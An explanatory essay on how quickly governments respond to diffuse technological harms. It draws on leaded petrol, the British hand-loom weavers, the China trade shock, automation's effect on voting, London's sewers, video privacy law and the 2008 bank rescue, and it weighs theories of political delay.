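# When governments respond quickly to diffuse technological shocks

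## What a diffuse technological shock is, and how the speed of a response is measured

A diffuse technological shock is a change that a technology causes, with harms spread across many people, places or years and no identifiable date on which it happened. For example, exhaust from leaded petrol put some lead into the blood of nearly every American child, but doctors could not trace it to particular cars. The long fall in hand weavers' earnings in industrial Britain is another example. A concentrated shock, such as a boiler explosion or mine flood, strikes a few people in one place at one time, and there is usually an owner to blame and a coroner to investigate.

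Governments usually respond sooner to concentrated shocks than to diffuse ones. When they have responded quickly to diffuse shocks, historians and social scientists have credited a few conditions: danger to the people in power, a persuasive claim that the winners owe something to the losers, mass protest, a visible disaster, and institutions that were already in place. The question matters more now because artificial intelligence may well have diffuse effects on jobs and safety.

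A government's response can be redistributive or regulatory. A redistributive response moves income towards those who lose, through a tax, a transfer or an insurance scheme. A regulatory response limits how people make or use the technology, or sets conditions on it. In the case of leaded gasoline, a levy on refiners to pay for treating poisoned children would have been redistributive, while a cap on the grams of lead in a gallon is regulatory. Delay does different damage in the two cases, because a government can at least pay a laid-off worker arrears, but a later cap does not undo the harm to children who have already grown up with lead.

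The economists Vickers and Ziebarth (2019), in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change*, also distinguish active responses, which governments adopt because of the new technology, from passive or automatic ones, which result from existing policies. Their example is American disability insurance, whose growth became one of the most important public responses to the decline of manufacturing work, although legislators did not design it for factory closures. A count of new laws alone would miss this response.

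### Three clocks

A government's response can be timed in three ways, and it may do well on one but not the others. The law clock runs from the first visible harm to an enacted law. The delivery clock runs from the law to the first money paid or the first rule enforced. These two clocks together make up the response lag. The durability clock runs from that first payment or enforcement until the measure lapses or is repealed. An emergency ban, for example, can be enacted quickly but end within a year.

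The main difficulty in measuring how quickly a government passes a law is deciding when to start counting. A workable rule is to start when someone outside the responsible firm publishes evidence of harm. This is later than when the harm began, and often much later than the first warning. If the evidence came long after the first warning, an honest account gives both dates. An automatic response relies on a law that existed before the harm, so only its delivery and durability remain to be timed.

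### Leaded petrol in the United States

Researchers at General Motors found in December 1921 that a small dose of tetraethyl lead, a highly poisonous compound, stopped engines from knocking, which allowed more powerful cars. Leaded petrol went on sale on 1 February 1923. The historians Rosner and Markowitz recount in *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985) that a chemistry professor had already warned the government's Public Health Service, in October 1922, that lead dust would probably linger over busy streets. When the Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked the manufacturers about it, Thomas Midgley, the additive's inventor, replied that they had no experimental data.

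A concentrated shock followed at Standard Oil's Bayway works in New Jersey, where men who handled the undiluted compound began to hallucinate and convulse. The first died on 25 October 1924, according to *The Ethyl conflict & the media* (Kovarik, 1994). By 30 October, five of the 49 men in the unit were dead and 35 others were severely ill. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) gives a later count of seven deaths. After the fifth death, New York City's board of health banned the sale of leaded petrol and made it a misdemeanour to use it in a motor, according to a news story in *Gasoline Additive Kills Standard Oil Scientists, Nov. 5, 1924* (2024). The New York Times reported the ban on 31 October, six days after the first death. New Jersey, Philadelphia and many other places followed, and New York City kept its ban for more than three years.

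The men at Bayway had breathed concentrated fumes, but motorists bought petrol with roughly one part of the additive in a thousand. The danger to them, and to anyone who lived near traffic, was the slow accumulation of lead. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, at first believed that cars would carry a second tank of the pure compound, but he corrected the mistake within days and turned his attention to lead dust. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes his speech of 21 April 1925, in which he predicted that the poisoning would come on "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government recognised the danger. He remarked that same month that Congress might pass a law if the additive "kills enough people soon enough to impress the public".

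The Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the lead additive for petrol, suspended sales in May 1925. The Public Health Service dates the halt to 5 May, while Rosner and Markowitz place the announcement at the end of a federal conference on 20 May. An expert committee then examined 252 men, including drivers and garage hands who had worked with leaded petrol for about two years. It reported in January 1926 that it saw "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that longer use might cause chronic disease and urged Congress to fund further study.

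Thirty-three years later, a second committee reviewed the outcome. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Report Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead* (1959) records that no state had adopted the safety rules proposed in 1926, that there was no federal law either, and that Ethyl's promise to comply had removed the pressure for one. Nobody had carried out the follow-up studies. Yearly use of tetraethyl lead had risen from 700,000 pounds to a peak of 510 million. Ethyl now wanted to raise the maximum dose, and the Surgeon General had no legal power to stop it. The committee regretted the missing data but accepted the increase.

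The evidence came from outside medicine. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who kept finding his samples contaminated as he tried to measure the age of the earth, published an estimate that the northern atmosphere held 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. A Senate committee heard him in 1966. In December 1970 Congress passed the Clean Air Act, which gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over fuel additives. Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted the first limit in their first years at the agency, write in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009) that before 1970 no federal agency had a clear mandate to protect the public from environmental hazards.

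Even then, the limit on lead in fuel came slowly. The agency proposed it on 23 February 1972, revised it on 10 January 1973, and issued it on 6 December 1973, after a court had given the agency thirty days to decide. EPA (1973) announced that the limit would fall in steps from 1.7 grams a gallon in July 1975 to 0.6 in July 1978. The additive makers sued, and three judges set the rule aside in January 1975. The full court restored it on 19 March 1976, and it took effect that year. EPA (1985) announced a further cut to 0.1 grams from January 1986, and the ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles began on 1 January 1996. By then, according to EPA (1996), lead in children's blood had fallen by 70 per cent.

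| | Deaths among workers | Slow poisoning of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25 October 1924 | 1965 (Patterson's estimate), or 1924–25 (public warnings) |
| Law clock | About six days, to New York City's ban | 5 years from the estimate, about 46 from the warnings, to the Clean Air Act |
| Delivery clock | None; the ban applied at once | Over 5 years to a limit in force, 25 to a full ban |
| Durability clock | Over three years in New York City, less elsewhere | Limits in force from 1976, stricter in 1982, 1985–86 and 1996 |

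The response lag for the same law on lead is five years if measured from visible harm and forty-six if measured from an earlier starting point. During the four decades between those starting points, industry did almost all the research on lead. Measuring from visible harm therefore makes a government that never looked for harm seem faster than it was, and looking needs funding that somebody has to vote for.

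The bans of 1924 came quickly because the deaths were few, close together and reported on front pages. The bans were also weak, because they were based on a fear of sudden madness, and experts could soon show that this danger did not apply to drivers. The limits of the 1970s were based on a better case that took longer to build, and they survived an attempt to undo them in the 1980s.

### Four tools for explaining delay

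In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson gave the basic reason why large groups with small stakes organise badly. Suppose a group would gain a total of V from some measure, one member would receive a fraction F of that gain, and winning the measure costs C. That member will pay for the campaign alone only if F × V is greater than C. Someone in a small group with large stakes often meets this condition, but nobody does in a large group with small stakes. Each member of the large group does better to let the others pay, because the measure benefits members whether or not they paid.

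Leaded petrol fits Olson's logic. Midgley estimated in 1923 that the additive could earn about $36 million a year. Suppose it cost each of 100 million Americans one dollar a year in lost health. Their combined loss would have been nearly three times the profit, yet a citizen who spent $50,000 on a successful campaign would have got back only a dollar a year. Olson's solution was the selective incentive, a benefit that only paying members receive, such as a trade union's insurance. Critics reply that people join environmental groups from which they gain almost nothing, and a suit by one such group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, led to the thirty-day court order of 1973. Olson's logic still allows for such groups, but implies that they will be few and slow to form.

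The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), sorted policies by who pays for them and who benefits.

| | A few pay | Many pay |
|---|---|---|
| A few benefit | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, as unions and employers do over labour law | Client politics: a small group wins a favour that hardly anyone opposes, as airlines did when regulators shielded them from competition |
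| Many benefit | Entrepreneurial politics: someone must act for an unorganised public against an organised industry, as with car safety | Majoritarian politics: most people pay and most expect to gain, as with old-age pensions |

A limit on lead belongs with car safety in the hardest box of Wilson's table. Henderson tried to act as the policy entrepreneur in 1925 and lost. Senator Edmund Muskie, who chaired the 1966 hearings and steered the Clean Air Act, had more success, but by then the carmakers had changed sides. Lead ruined the catalytic converters they planned to use to meet the new exhaust standards, and General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. On 10 January 1973 the EPA ordered petrol stations to stock an unleaded grade by July 1974, to protect the converters. The same day it only re-proposed the limit that would protect children, which took three more years to come into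 force. The comparison is imperfect because damage to a converter is easier to prove than damage to a child, but the difference is what one would expect from Wilson's table.

Redistributive responses can fall into any of these categories. Aid for one stricken town, paid for by all taxpayers, is client politics and fairly easy to enact. When the losers are scattered across a whole country, aid is a majoritarian matter and has to wait until most voters think they might need it.

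John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) deals with timing. From interviews with people in and around the federal government in the late 1970s, Kingdon concluded that recognised problems, worked-out solutions and political moods develop largely independently. Laws pass in the short periods when all three coincide, which Kingdon called policy windows, usually because a persistent person has connected them. In 1925 the problem with leaded petrol was recognised, but the other two conditions were mostly missing. Alcohol and benzene blends could also stop knocking, but the makers told the federal conference that no substitute would do, and no agency had the authority to overrule them. By 1973 an agency existed, the public mood favoured it, and unleaded fuel was on the way. Even so, the oil embargo nearly closed the window, and senior officials told Bridbord and Hanson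 that removing lead was politically impossible. The weakness of Kingdon's idea is that any law, once passed, can be said to have had its window, so the idea explains something only if the problem, the solution and the mood can each be dated from evidence other than the law itself.

*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, argues that policy stays the same for long periods and then changes suddenly because a small circle of officials, firms and experts often holds a "policy monopoly", controlling both how an issue is understood and where it is decided. Change comes when critics alter that understanding or take the issue to a different forum, and each success draws in more newcomers. Their later work on public budgets found the same pattern, with many tiny changes, a few enormous ones and not much in between. The lead industry held a nearly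 complete policy monopoly for forty years. Robert Kehoe, the medical director of Ethyl, also ran the laboratory that produced most of the research, and he taught that some lead in the body was natural and harmless below a threshold. The monopoly broke when a geochemist changed how the issue was understood and it moved from the Public Health Service to the Senate, a new agency and the courts. The Public Health Service's parent department opposed the limit on lead to the end.

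### The missing cases

A serious flaw in the evidence on fast responses is that people write books about disasters that produced laws but rarely about disasters after which nothing happened. Suppose that eight out of ten famous quick laws followed a disaster. That sounds like strong evidence that disasters prompt quick laws, but if a hundred comparable disasters occurred in the same period, only eight in a hundred were followed by such a law, which may be no higher than the rate in quiet years.

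Bayway was the third plant where the additive in leaded petrol killed workers. Since September 1923, at least two men had died at Dayton, Ohio, and four at DuPont's works in Deepwater, New Jersey, where the New York Times later counted more than 300 poisonings in two years. These earlier deaths brought no bans. The editor of Deepwater's local paper told the Times that DuPont suppressed news about the plant, and the company also controlled the hospital that treated the men. Bayway was across the harbour from the biggest newspaper market in the world. Workers died at all three plants, but Bayway differed in that reporters could get the story. A study of Bayway alone would miss this difference and conclude that deaths at work bring quick bans.

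Quick responses can be forgotten too. Kovarik notes that when Chicago banned leaded petrol in 1984, the New York Times called the ordinance the first of its kind, although the paper had covered the bans of the 1920s. A list of remembered cases is therefore unreliable in both directions. The remedy is to check each supposed condition against cases where it was present and nothing followed. The best evidence comes from sets of cases assembled without regard to the outcome, such as every country that fought a given war or every mining disaster above a certain death toll.

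## Why slow, scattered losses usually get a slow answer

Chemists could eventually measure lead in people's blood. The harm from a technology that reduces incomes is harder to trace, because it acts through markets, where many other things affect wages at the same time. Such losses tend to go unanswered because obstacles arise at each stage. Earnings fall over years, so no single event marks the loss. People then disagree about whether the cause is technology, war, taxes or foreign competition. The losers are scattered or have few votes, and few politicians depend on them. If they do become angry enough to swing an election, they may blame trade, migrants or the political class instead of the technology.

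British hand-loom weavers, American factory workers facing Chinese imports, and people in routine jobs since the 1980s all suffered slow, scattered losses and got help late or not at all. Scholars have studied them partly for that reason, so their histories can show how governments fail to respond to such losses, but not how often they do.

### The hand-loom weavers

Between about 1780 and 1800, weaving cotton by hand paid well in Britain. New machines spun yarn so cheaply that manufacturers needed many more weavers, and newcomers could learn the work quickly and do it at home. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) estimates that a weaver's weekly earnings then fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while those of cotton factory workers stayed at around 120. Adjusted for prices, weavers' earnings more than halved over those fourteen years, and by 1820 they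 were about a quarter of their level in the good years.

Hand-loom weavers' losses showed up as lower pay rates rather than unemployment. The number of weavers rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820 and was still about that high in the early 1830s. Weavers responded to lower rates by working longer. Contemporaries believed that weavers had normally worked four days a week in the 1790s, and that by the 1830s they worked fourteen to sixteen hours a day, six days a week.

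The weavers asked Parliament for a minimum wage, and in May 1808 the MP George Rose moved for a bill. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he said he acted "not from a conviction of the propriety" of the idea but because the weavers wanted it. Almost every speaker expressed sympathy, but they disagreed about the cause of the weavers' hardship. Davies Giddy thought that high wages had once drawn too many people into the trade. Sir Robert Peel, a cotton master, blamed the closing of foreign markets, and Alexander Baring blamed the government's own wartime restrictions on trade. Rose withdrew the motion the same day. Weavers at Royton, near Manchester, responded with a handbill about their sufferings, reproduced in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest*.

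The MPs had a point about the cause. Rates for weaving had been falling since about 1800, when almost nobody used a power loom. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, compared with nearly 250,000 hand-loom weavers. Crowding in the trade and the war must account for much of the early fall, although machines partly caused the crowding, since many of the new weavers were spinners whom the new mills had displaced. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the fall mainly to the power loom, which is more convincing for the 1820s and after, as Britain had at least 100,000 power looms by 1833.

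Weavers kept petitioning Parliament for help. When weavers from Lancaster asked for a minimum wage in 1809, Giddy opposed them at once, "out of lenity to the petitioners themselves", according to Hansard. Two years later a committee considered petitions from Manchester, Bolton and Paisley, as recorded in Hansard's *On Petition of Several Weavers*. By 1827 there was less doubt about the cause, and the Select Committee on Emigration, in *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*, described the move from hand looms to power looms as in "gradual but certain progress". Yet in 1828 the minister Charles Grant told the Commons that its committees had already found a legal minimum wage "inadmissible in principle", Hansard reports.

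According to Hansard, the MP John Maxwell asked in 1834 for an inquiry into the distress of what he said were 500,000 weavers. After petitions with more than 112,000 names, committees sat that year and the next and recommended a law on wages. The 1835 debate, recorded in Hansard's *Hand-loom Weavers*, shows how opponents of a remedy can use a dispute over the cause. The committee had blamed machinery, war taxes, changes to the currency, exports of yarn, and competition among masters with low profits. Charles Poulett Thomson, the President of the Board of Trade, asked how a minimum wage could cure any of these. The House voted 129 to 41 against even letting Maxwell introduce his bill.

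Some of the objections to a wage floor were sound. In Coventry, masters had broken a table of prices within a week of agreeing to it with their men. In Lyon, an official tariff for silk weavers had ended in an armed rising. A wage floor would probably have put many weavers out of work, because the looms they competed with could produce four times as much. But the opponents offered little instead beyond advising weavers to find another trade. Maxwell replied that there were already too many farm labourers and that unions in other trades kept newcomers out.

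His ally William Gillon then pointed out that Parliament had just voted £20 million to compensate West Indian slave-owners, and offered to second a grant of the same size for the weavers. Nobody accepted the offer. Parliament had imposed the slave-owners' loss by a single law, and each owner could list what he had lost, whereas a weaver could show only that his pay had been falling gradually for thirty years.

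Weavers also had little influence in elections. Acemoglu and Johnson note that fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and the Reform Act of that year tied the vote to property, which few weavers had. Counting from the petitions of 1808, weavers had waited 27 years for a law to help them by the time of Maxwell's defeat, and they never got one.

### What the Factory Acts covered

Parliament did pass laws about cotton mills in these years, and they could be mistaken for an answer to the weavers.

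| Act | Whom it protected | Main limits | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Apprentices up to 21 | No night work; 12 hours a day | Local visitors, often friends of the owners |
| 1819 | Children in cotton mills | None under 9; 12 hours under 16 | No effective means |
| 1831 | Everyone under 18 | 12 hours a day | None |
| 1833 | Children and youths in cotton and woollen mills | None under 9; 8 hours from 9 to 13; 12 hours from 13 to 18 | Four inspectors with power to impose penalties |

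Sir Robert Peel, who promoted the 1802 Act, spoke against the weavers' bill six years later. According to UK Parliament's *Early factory legislation*, he wanted humane treatment for the pauper children who worked in mills like his own. The historian Joanna Innes writes in *Origins of the Factory Acts* that magistrates gradually stopped appointing visitors, who seldom reported, and that most owners stopped registering, though Peel continued to. The first salaried inspectors came 31 years after this first law. Even then, according to UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act*, four men had to cover some 4,000 mills, and owners widely evaded the rules.

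The four Acts regulated the work of children and youths in factories. None of them limited an adult's hours, set anyone's wages or paid anything to a man whose trade was disappearing. He could turn to the parish for poor relief, but Parliament had made the terms harsher in 1834. Children in a mill had some of the advantages of a concentrated shock, because they worked in a known building with a known owner and campaigners could compare them with slaves. The weavers worked at home, and an MP who wanted to regulate their pay faced the belief that a grown man's bargain was his own affair.

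### Chinese imports and the American factory worker

Import competition took away jobs in much the same way that technology does, and economists have measured its effects on individual workers unusually well. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its exports to the United States surged until about 2010. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) estimates that competition from these imports eliminated 1.5 to 2 million American manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment in those years.

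In an earlier study, *Trade Adjustment*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues used Social Security records to follow individual workers from 1992 to 2007. They grouped people by the industry they had worked in at the start, so that later job changes would not distort the comparison. Because American demand might also have driven imports, they isolated China's part by using the growth of Chinese sales to eight other rich countries. They compared a worker in an industry at the 75th percentile of exposure with one in an industry at the 25th. Over the whole period, the more exposed worker earned less by a total of 46 per cent of one year's starting pay. Low-paid workers lost most, often moving from one threatened factory to another, while high earners changed employers with little loss of earnings.

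The United States already had a programme for these people, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which offers income support and retraining to workers who lose their jobs to imports. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), a history from the Washington research centre Equitable Growth, traces the idea to 1954, when the president of the steelworkers' union proposed it to a government commission, which rejected it by 16 votes to one. Congress enacted it in 1962 as part of a bargain for lower tariffs. Workers could receive up to 75 per cent of their old wage for a year, including unemployment insurance.

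Officials rejected all 26 petitions before the first approvals in November 1969, so workers waited seven years for any help. The law required them to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss. The weavers' case in Parliament had also failed over the question of causes.

In 1974 Congress loosened the eligibility test for Trade Adjustment Assistance and gave officials 60 days to decide on claims, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then took a harder line, and approval rates dropped from 81 per cent in 1980 to below 15 per cent in each of the next two years. So few people applied afterwards that one expert suspected many thought the programme had been abolished. When Chinese imports surged, the programme covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, of whom fewer than 50,000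 entered training.

In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2007 to measure how little this mattered to the places that lost. The table gives the estimated ten-year effect of each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker.

| Item | Change in dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Wage and salary income, per working-age adult | −549 |
| All government transfers, per resident | +58 |
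| Medical benefits | +18 |
| Retirement benefits | +10 |
| Disability insurance | +8.40 |
| Federal income assistance | +7.20 |
| Unemployment benefits | +3.42 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | +0.23 |

Some of the smaller estimates are imprecise, and the figures in the first two rows are averages over different populations. Per worker, transfers rose by about $113, which would still replace only about a fifth of the lost pay. Disability insurance, the passive response Vickers and Ziebarth singled out, grew by about 36 times as much as the programme Congress had designed for the purpose. The large programmes responded because eligibility did not depend on why someone had become poor.

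Studies disagree about whether the help was worthwhile. A 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department put the net loss to society at $53,802 per participant, mainly because trainees gave up earnings while they studied. But it followed participants for only four years, during a deep recession. The economist Benjamin Hyman later used a better comparison. Some government investigators approve far more petitions than others, so similar workers get different answers largely by luck. Those who drew a lenient investigator and retrained earned about $50,000 more over ten years, after giving up roughly $10,000 during training. Hyman and two colleagues also studied a wage insurance scheme, which from 2009 paid displaced workers over 50 part of the gap between their old and new wages. It raised earnings by $18,000 over four years and paid for itself.

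The programme failed mainly because it did not reach people, and much of the reason was political. Presidents supported it to get a trade deal and lost interest once they had the deal. Unions called it "burial insurance" and focused on stopping imports. Conservatives and business groups feared that it would pay the wrong people or grow into a larger welfare state, so administrators concentrated on keeping claimants out. In 1974 Congress created a trust fund meant to grow with imports, much like an automatic trigger, but nobody ever put it into effect. Congress let the programme's authority lapse in 2022, and since then the programme has dealt only with workers it had already approved.

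According to Equitable Growth's summary of his work, the political scientist Yotam Margalit found that job losses due to foreign competition reduced the governing party's vote in the 2004 election more than other job losses did. The effect was larger where officials had turned down more of the workers who applied for help. Autor and colleagues reported in 2025 that, over the longer run, regions exposed to foreign competition elected more politicians from the right wing of the Republican Party, often in place of moderate Democrats.

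### Robots, routine work and the vote

Since the 1980s, robots and office software have taken over much routine work, meaning tasks that follow fixed rules, such as welding a seam or keeping accounts. Frey and Rahbari's *Automation and its enemies* cites an estimate that each industrial robot in the United States replaced about 3.3 jobs and lowered wages. Surveys suggest that many of the people at risk would have liked help, and governments might have acted if those people had asked for it.

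Thewissen and Rueda (2019), in *Automation and the Welfare State*, combined surveys from 17 European countries between 2002 and 2012 with a score for how routine each person's occupation was. People in more routine jobs were more likely to want the government to reduce differences in income. The link was stronger among the better paid, who had more to lose. Busemeyer and Sahm (2022), in *Social Investment, Redistribution or Basic Income?*, also used European survey data. People at higher risk of automation were more supportive of redistribution but, on some measures of risk, less supportive of "social investment" such as education and training. This is a problem for governments, which usually offer training. Risk had no clear link with support for a basic income. Both studies compare different people at the same moment, so something else about people in routine jobs could shape their opinions.

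In *The 'Losers of Automation'*, Im, Mayer and colleagues (2019) found that people in 11 western European countries were more likely to vote for the radical right if their jobs were at greater risk of automation. The tendency was strongest among those who felt they were only just managing on their income.

Any study that classifies people by their present job can misjudge their exposure to automation, because a welder who lost his job to a robot and now drives a van will appear as a van driver. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right*, avoided this problem by estimating which jobs each respondent would probably have held in the labour market before robots arrived. They multiplied these estimates by how easily machines could do those jobs and by how fast the country was installing robots. Across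 13 countries between 1999 and 2015, people who were more exposed gave more support to the radical right, even after the study controlled for hostility to immigrants, cultural traditionalism and the effects of globalisation.

Frey and Rahbari report that Donald Trump's largest gains in 2016 over Mitt Romney's 2012 result came in places that had adopted more robots, and that Sweden's radical right did better where more people held jobs at risk. The study of the 2016 election also calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if exposure to robots had stopped growing shortly before the election. Trump won each state by less than one percentage point, so even a small effect would be enough to produce this result.

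Radical-right parties campaign mostly on immigration, trade and national identity, so governments learn little about automation from election results. Nicole Wu's *Misattributed Blame?* (2022) found the same shift of blame in American opinion. In a 2016 national survey, workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free-trade agreements and to want less immigration. Some may have been right to blame trade, since imports and machines often hit the same industries. But Autor and colleagues found that exposure to Chinese imports and exposure to computers were almost unrelated across local labour markets, so the two mostly did their damage in different places. Frey and Rahbari cite a 2017 poll in which 85 per cent of Americans favoured restricting machines to dangerous work, but this opinion had little effect on law because few people voted on it.

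### Did growth make special help unnecessary?

The main argument against helping people who lose out to a particular technology is that economic growth helps them more. Machines make goods cheaper, people spend what they save, and employers create new work. Help tied to a declining trade may also keep people in it, as Giddy feared in 1808. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, accept the argument for the long run, since more jobs have appeared than disappeared over two centuries. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that British output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent from 1840 to 1900. By 2013, the places in America hit by Chinese imports had gained as many jobs outside manufacturing as they had lost in it.

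Allen estimates that between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages by only 12. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts disputes the size of this gap in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020). He calculates that Allen's method should give 39 per cent for output, and newer data show output per worker only 16 per cent higher in 1820 than in 1770, against 12 per cent for wages. Two other series show real wages rising by 35 and 46.5 per cent between 1780 and 1840, though Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them. He argues that workers' share of national income hardly changed, and that wages rose slowly because economic growth was slow.

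That is a serious correction to the story of industrialists taking all the gains, but whichever average is right, the weavers' earnings fell by about three-quarters, and slow growth left them fewer other jobs to move to. A weaver who was 30 in 1806 would have been 64 by 1840, when, on Allen's figures, average wages began to keep up with output.

The American data allow a sharper test because they track workers separately from the places where they live. Autor and colleagues found that the recovering towns had filled their new jobs with other workers: younger people, women, immigrants and college graduates. About two-thirds of the employment growth was in jobs in the bottom third of the pay scale. The older factory workers mostly stayed, and were less likely to move away than similar workers elsewhere. In 2019, nearly two decades after the shock began, they still earned less than comparable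 workers, except for the best-paid third, who had caught up.

Another version of the argument is that the losses were too small to need special treatment. National Review's *Learning the Right Lessons from the "China Shock"* (2024), an opinion piece, compares an estimated 90,000 manufacturing jobs lost per year with the five million Americans who leave an employer in a typical month. The comparison is a fair guide to the national job market and helps explain why Washington could overlook the losses, but it is a poor guide to the harm. Many of those five million leave for something better, whereas the worker-level studies measure the losses that remained after people took any new job they could find. Generous help also costs less when fewer people need it.

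Robots in Germany are a better case for the optimists. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues found that between 1994 and 2014, new jobs in business services made up for the manufacturing jobs that robots removed. Existing factory workers were no more likely to lose their jobs, and many moved to different work with the same employer. The losses fell on young people whom the factories would otherwise have hired. Similarly, in the American towns, Autor and colleagues attribute 56 per cent of the long decline in manufacturing employment to young workers who never entered it. People whom a factory never hired receive no redundancy notice and do not qualify for programmes that begin with a layoff.

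## When the people in power are at risk themselves

The MPs who turned down the hand-loom weavers did not weave for a living, and neither did most of their voters, so elite exposure was close to nil. Elite exposure is the degree to which decision-makers, or the well-off groups they listen to, bear a harm themselves. Legislators may suffer the harm themselves, or the risk may reach middle- and upper-income voters, who then want the protection that poorer people have wanted all along. Harm to legislators has produced some very quick laws, though they can be narrow. Risk among voters seems to have more to do with how generous help is than with how soon it comes.

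### A river and a rental list

Flush toilets became popular in London's wealthier homes in the first half of the nineteenth century. Their waste went straight into the Thames, according to the London Museum's *A very smelly summer in the city*. Cholera killed about 14,000 Londoners in 1848–49 and more than 10,000 in 1853–54. The physician John Snow argued in 1849 that the disease spread through dirty water, but most doctors blamed foul air. Parliament created a Metropolitan Board of Works in 1855 to build sewers, then repeatedly refused to pay for them, according to the German broadcaster DW. The Board and the government also quarrelled over where the sewers should empty, because a more distant outfall cost more, as Habitats & Heritage's *The Great Stink* notes.

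In June 1858 a heatwave baked the sewage on the riverbanks. The expensive, newly rebuilt Palace of Westminster stood beside the water, and attempts to mask the smell failed. Historic England records talk of moving Parliament elsewhere. Benjamin Disraeli, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, introduced a bill on 15 July, and it became law 18 days later, on 2 August. The act let the Board borrow £3 million and removed the government's veto over its designs.

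Members who believed that foul air caused cholera had reason to think the smell could kill them. They were wrong about the smell, but the sewers they paid for kept the city's waste away from its drinking water. When cholera returned in 1866, it killed more than 5,000 people in the East End, the part of London that the new system did not yet serve.

The smell was not the only reason Parliament acted. The Board's engineer, Joseph Bazalgette, already had a detailed plan, and members were hurrying to finish before the session ended because Parliament would not sit again until February. The epidemics had also helped create the Board. But although they had killed some 24,000 people, Parliament agreed to pay for the sewers only after its members had spent several weeks of a hot summer beside the river.

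Home video brought a different kind of diffuse harm, because by the mid-1980s American video shops had records of what each customer had rented. In September 1987 the Senate was considering the Supreme Court nomination of Robert Bork, a federal judge who denied that the Constitution contained a general right to privacy. A reporter for the Washington City Paper asked Bork's video shop for his rentals, and the paper published the list of 146 innocuous films on 25 September. EPIC's *Video Privacy Protection Act*, a history by a privacy campaign group, concludes that the article's main achievement was to scare Congress.

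The bill that followed barred video shops from disclosing a customer's rental records without permission. The Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Video Privacy Protection Bill* reported that the House passed it by voice vote, a week after the Senate. President Reagan signed it on 5 November 1988.

| | London's sewers | Video rental records |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1849 (Snow's argument about water), or June 1858 (the smell at Westminster) | 25 September 1987 |
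| Law clock | 9 years, or about 7 weeks | Just over 13 months |
| Delivery clock | Nearly 7 years to the opening of the main southern works | None; customers could sue at once |
| Durability clock | Sewers still in use | Still in force, amended in 2013 |

Voice votes leave no record of who voted for what, let alone why, so nobody can prove that members were thinking of their own rentals. But the law's scope suggests that they may have been. The Congressional Record (1988) shows that the Senate bill originally covered library records as well. Those provisions were dropped in committee, where senators could not agree on how much access the police should have to the records. General federal privacy rules for medical records, which most people would rather keep secret than their film rentals, took effect only in 2003.

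### Legislators and their own money

Roll-call votes are better evidence than two individual cases because they include legislators who were not exposed. In *The Personal Wealth Interests of Politicians and Government Intervention in the Economy*, Tahoun and van Lent (2019) studied the 2008 bank rescue using the financial disclosures that members of Congress must file each year. The Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal on 20 September. The House rejected a version of it by 228 to 205 on 29 September, and share prices fell sharply the same day. On 3 October the House passed an amended bill authorising $700 billion, by 263 to 171.

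Of the 434 members, 126 held shares in financial institutions, worth between $23.3 million and $74.5 million in total (members report values in bands). Tahoun and van Lent estimated the chance that a member would vote yes, allowing for party, ideology, campaign donations and opinion in the member's district. In September it was 67 per cent for members with financial shares and 41 per cent for the rest. In October, after party leaders applied more pressure, it was 73 per cent for members with financial shares and 54 per cent for the rest.

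These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the shareholdings mattered. If the 126 investors had supported the bill at the same rate as other members in October, it would have received about 24 fewer votes in favor and still passed comfortably. In September, it would have received about 290 votes and passed four days sooner if all members had supported it at the investors' rate.

Members who hold bank shares may support a rescue because they think banks are important or because they noticed the crisis earlier, rather than to protect their own money. Tahoun and van Lent tested these explanations in several ways. Members who had owned financial shares in earlier years but had since sold them presumably thought as highly of banks as current owners did, yet they were no more likely to support the rescue than members who had never invested. Owning the shares also did not predict votes on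 matters that could not affect their value. Losses on the pension plans of members' spouses, which members' own beliefs could hardly have caused, did predict support. Tahoun and van Lent acknowledge that they cannot fully separate self-interest from belief or better information without assigning shares at random.

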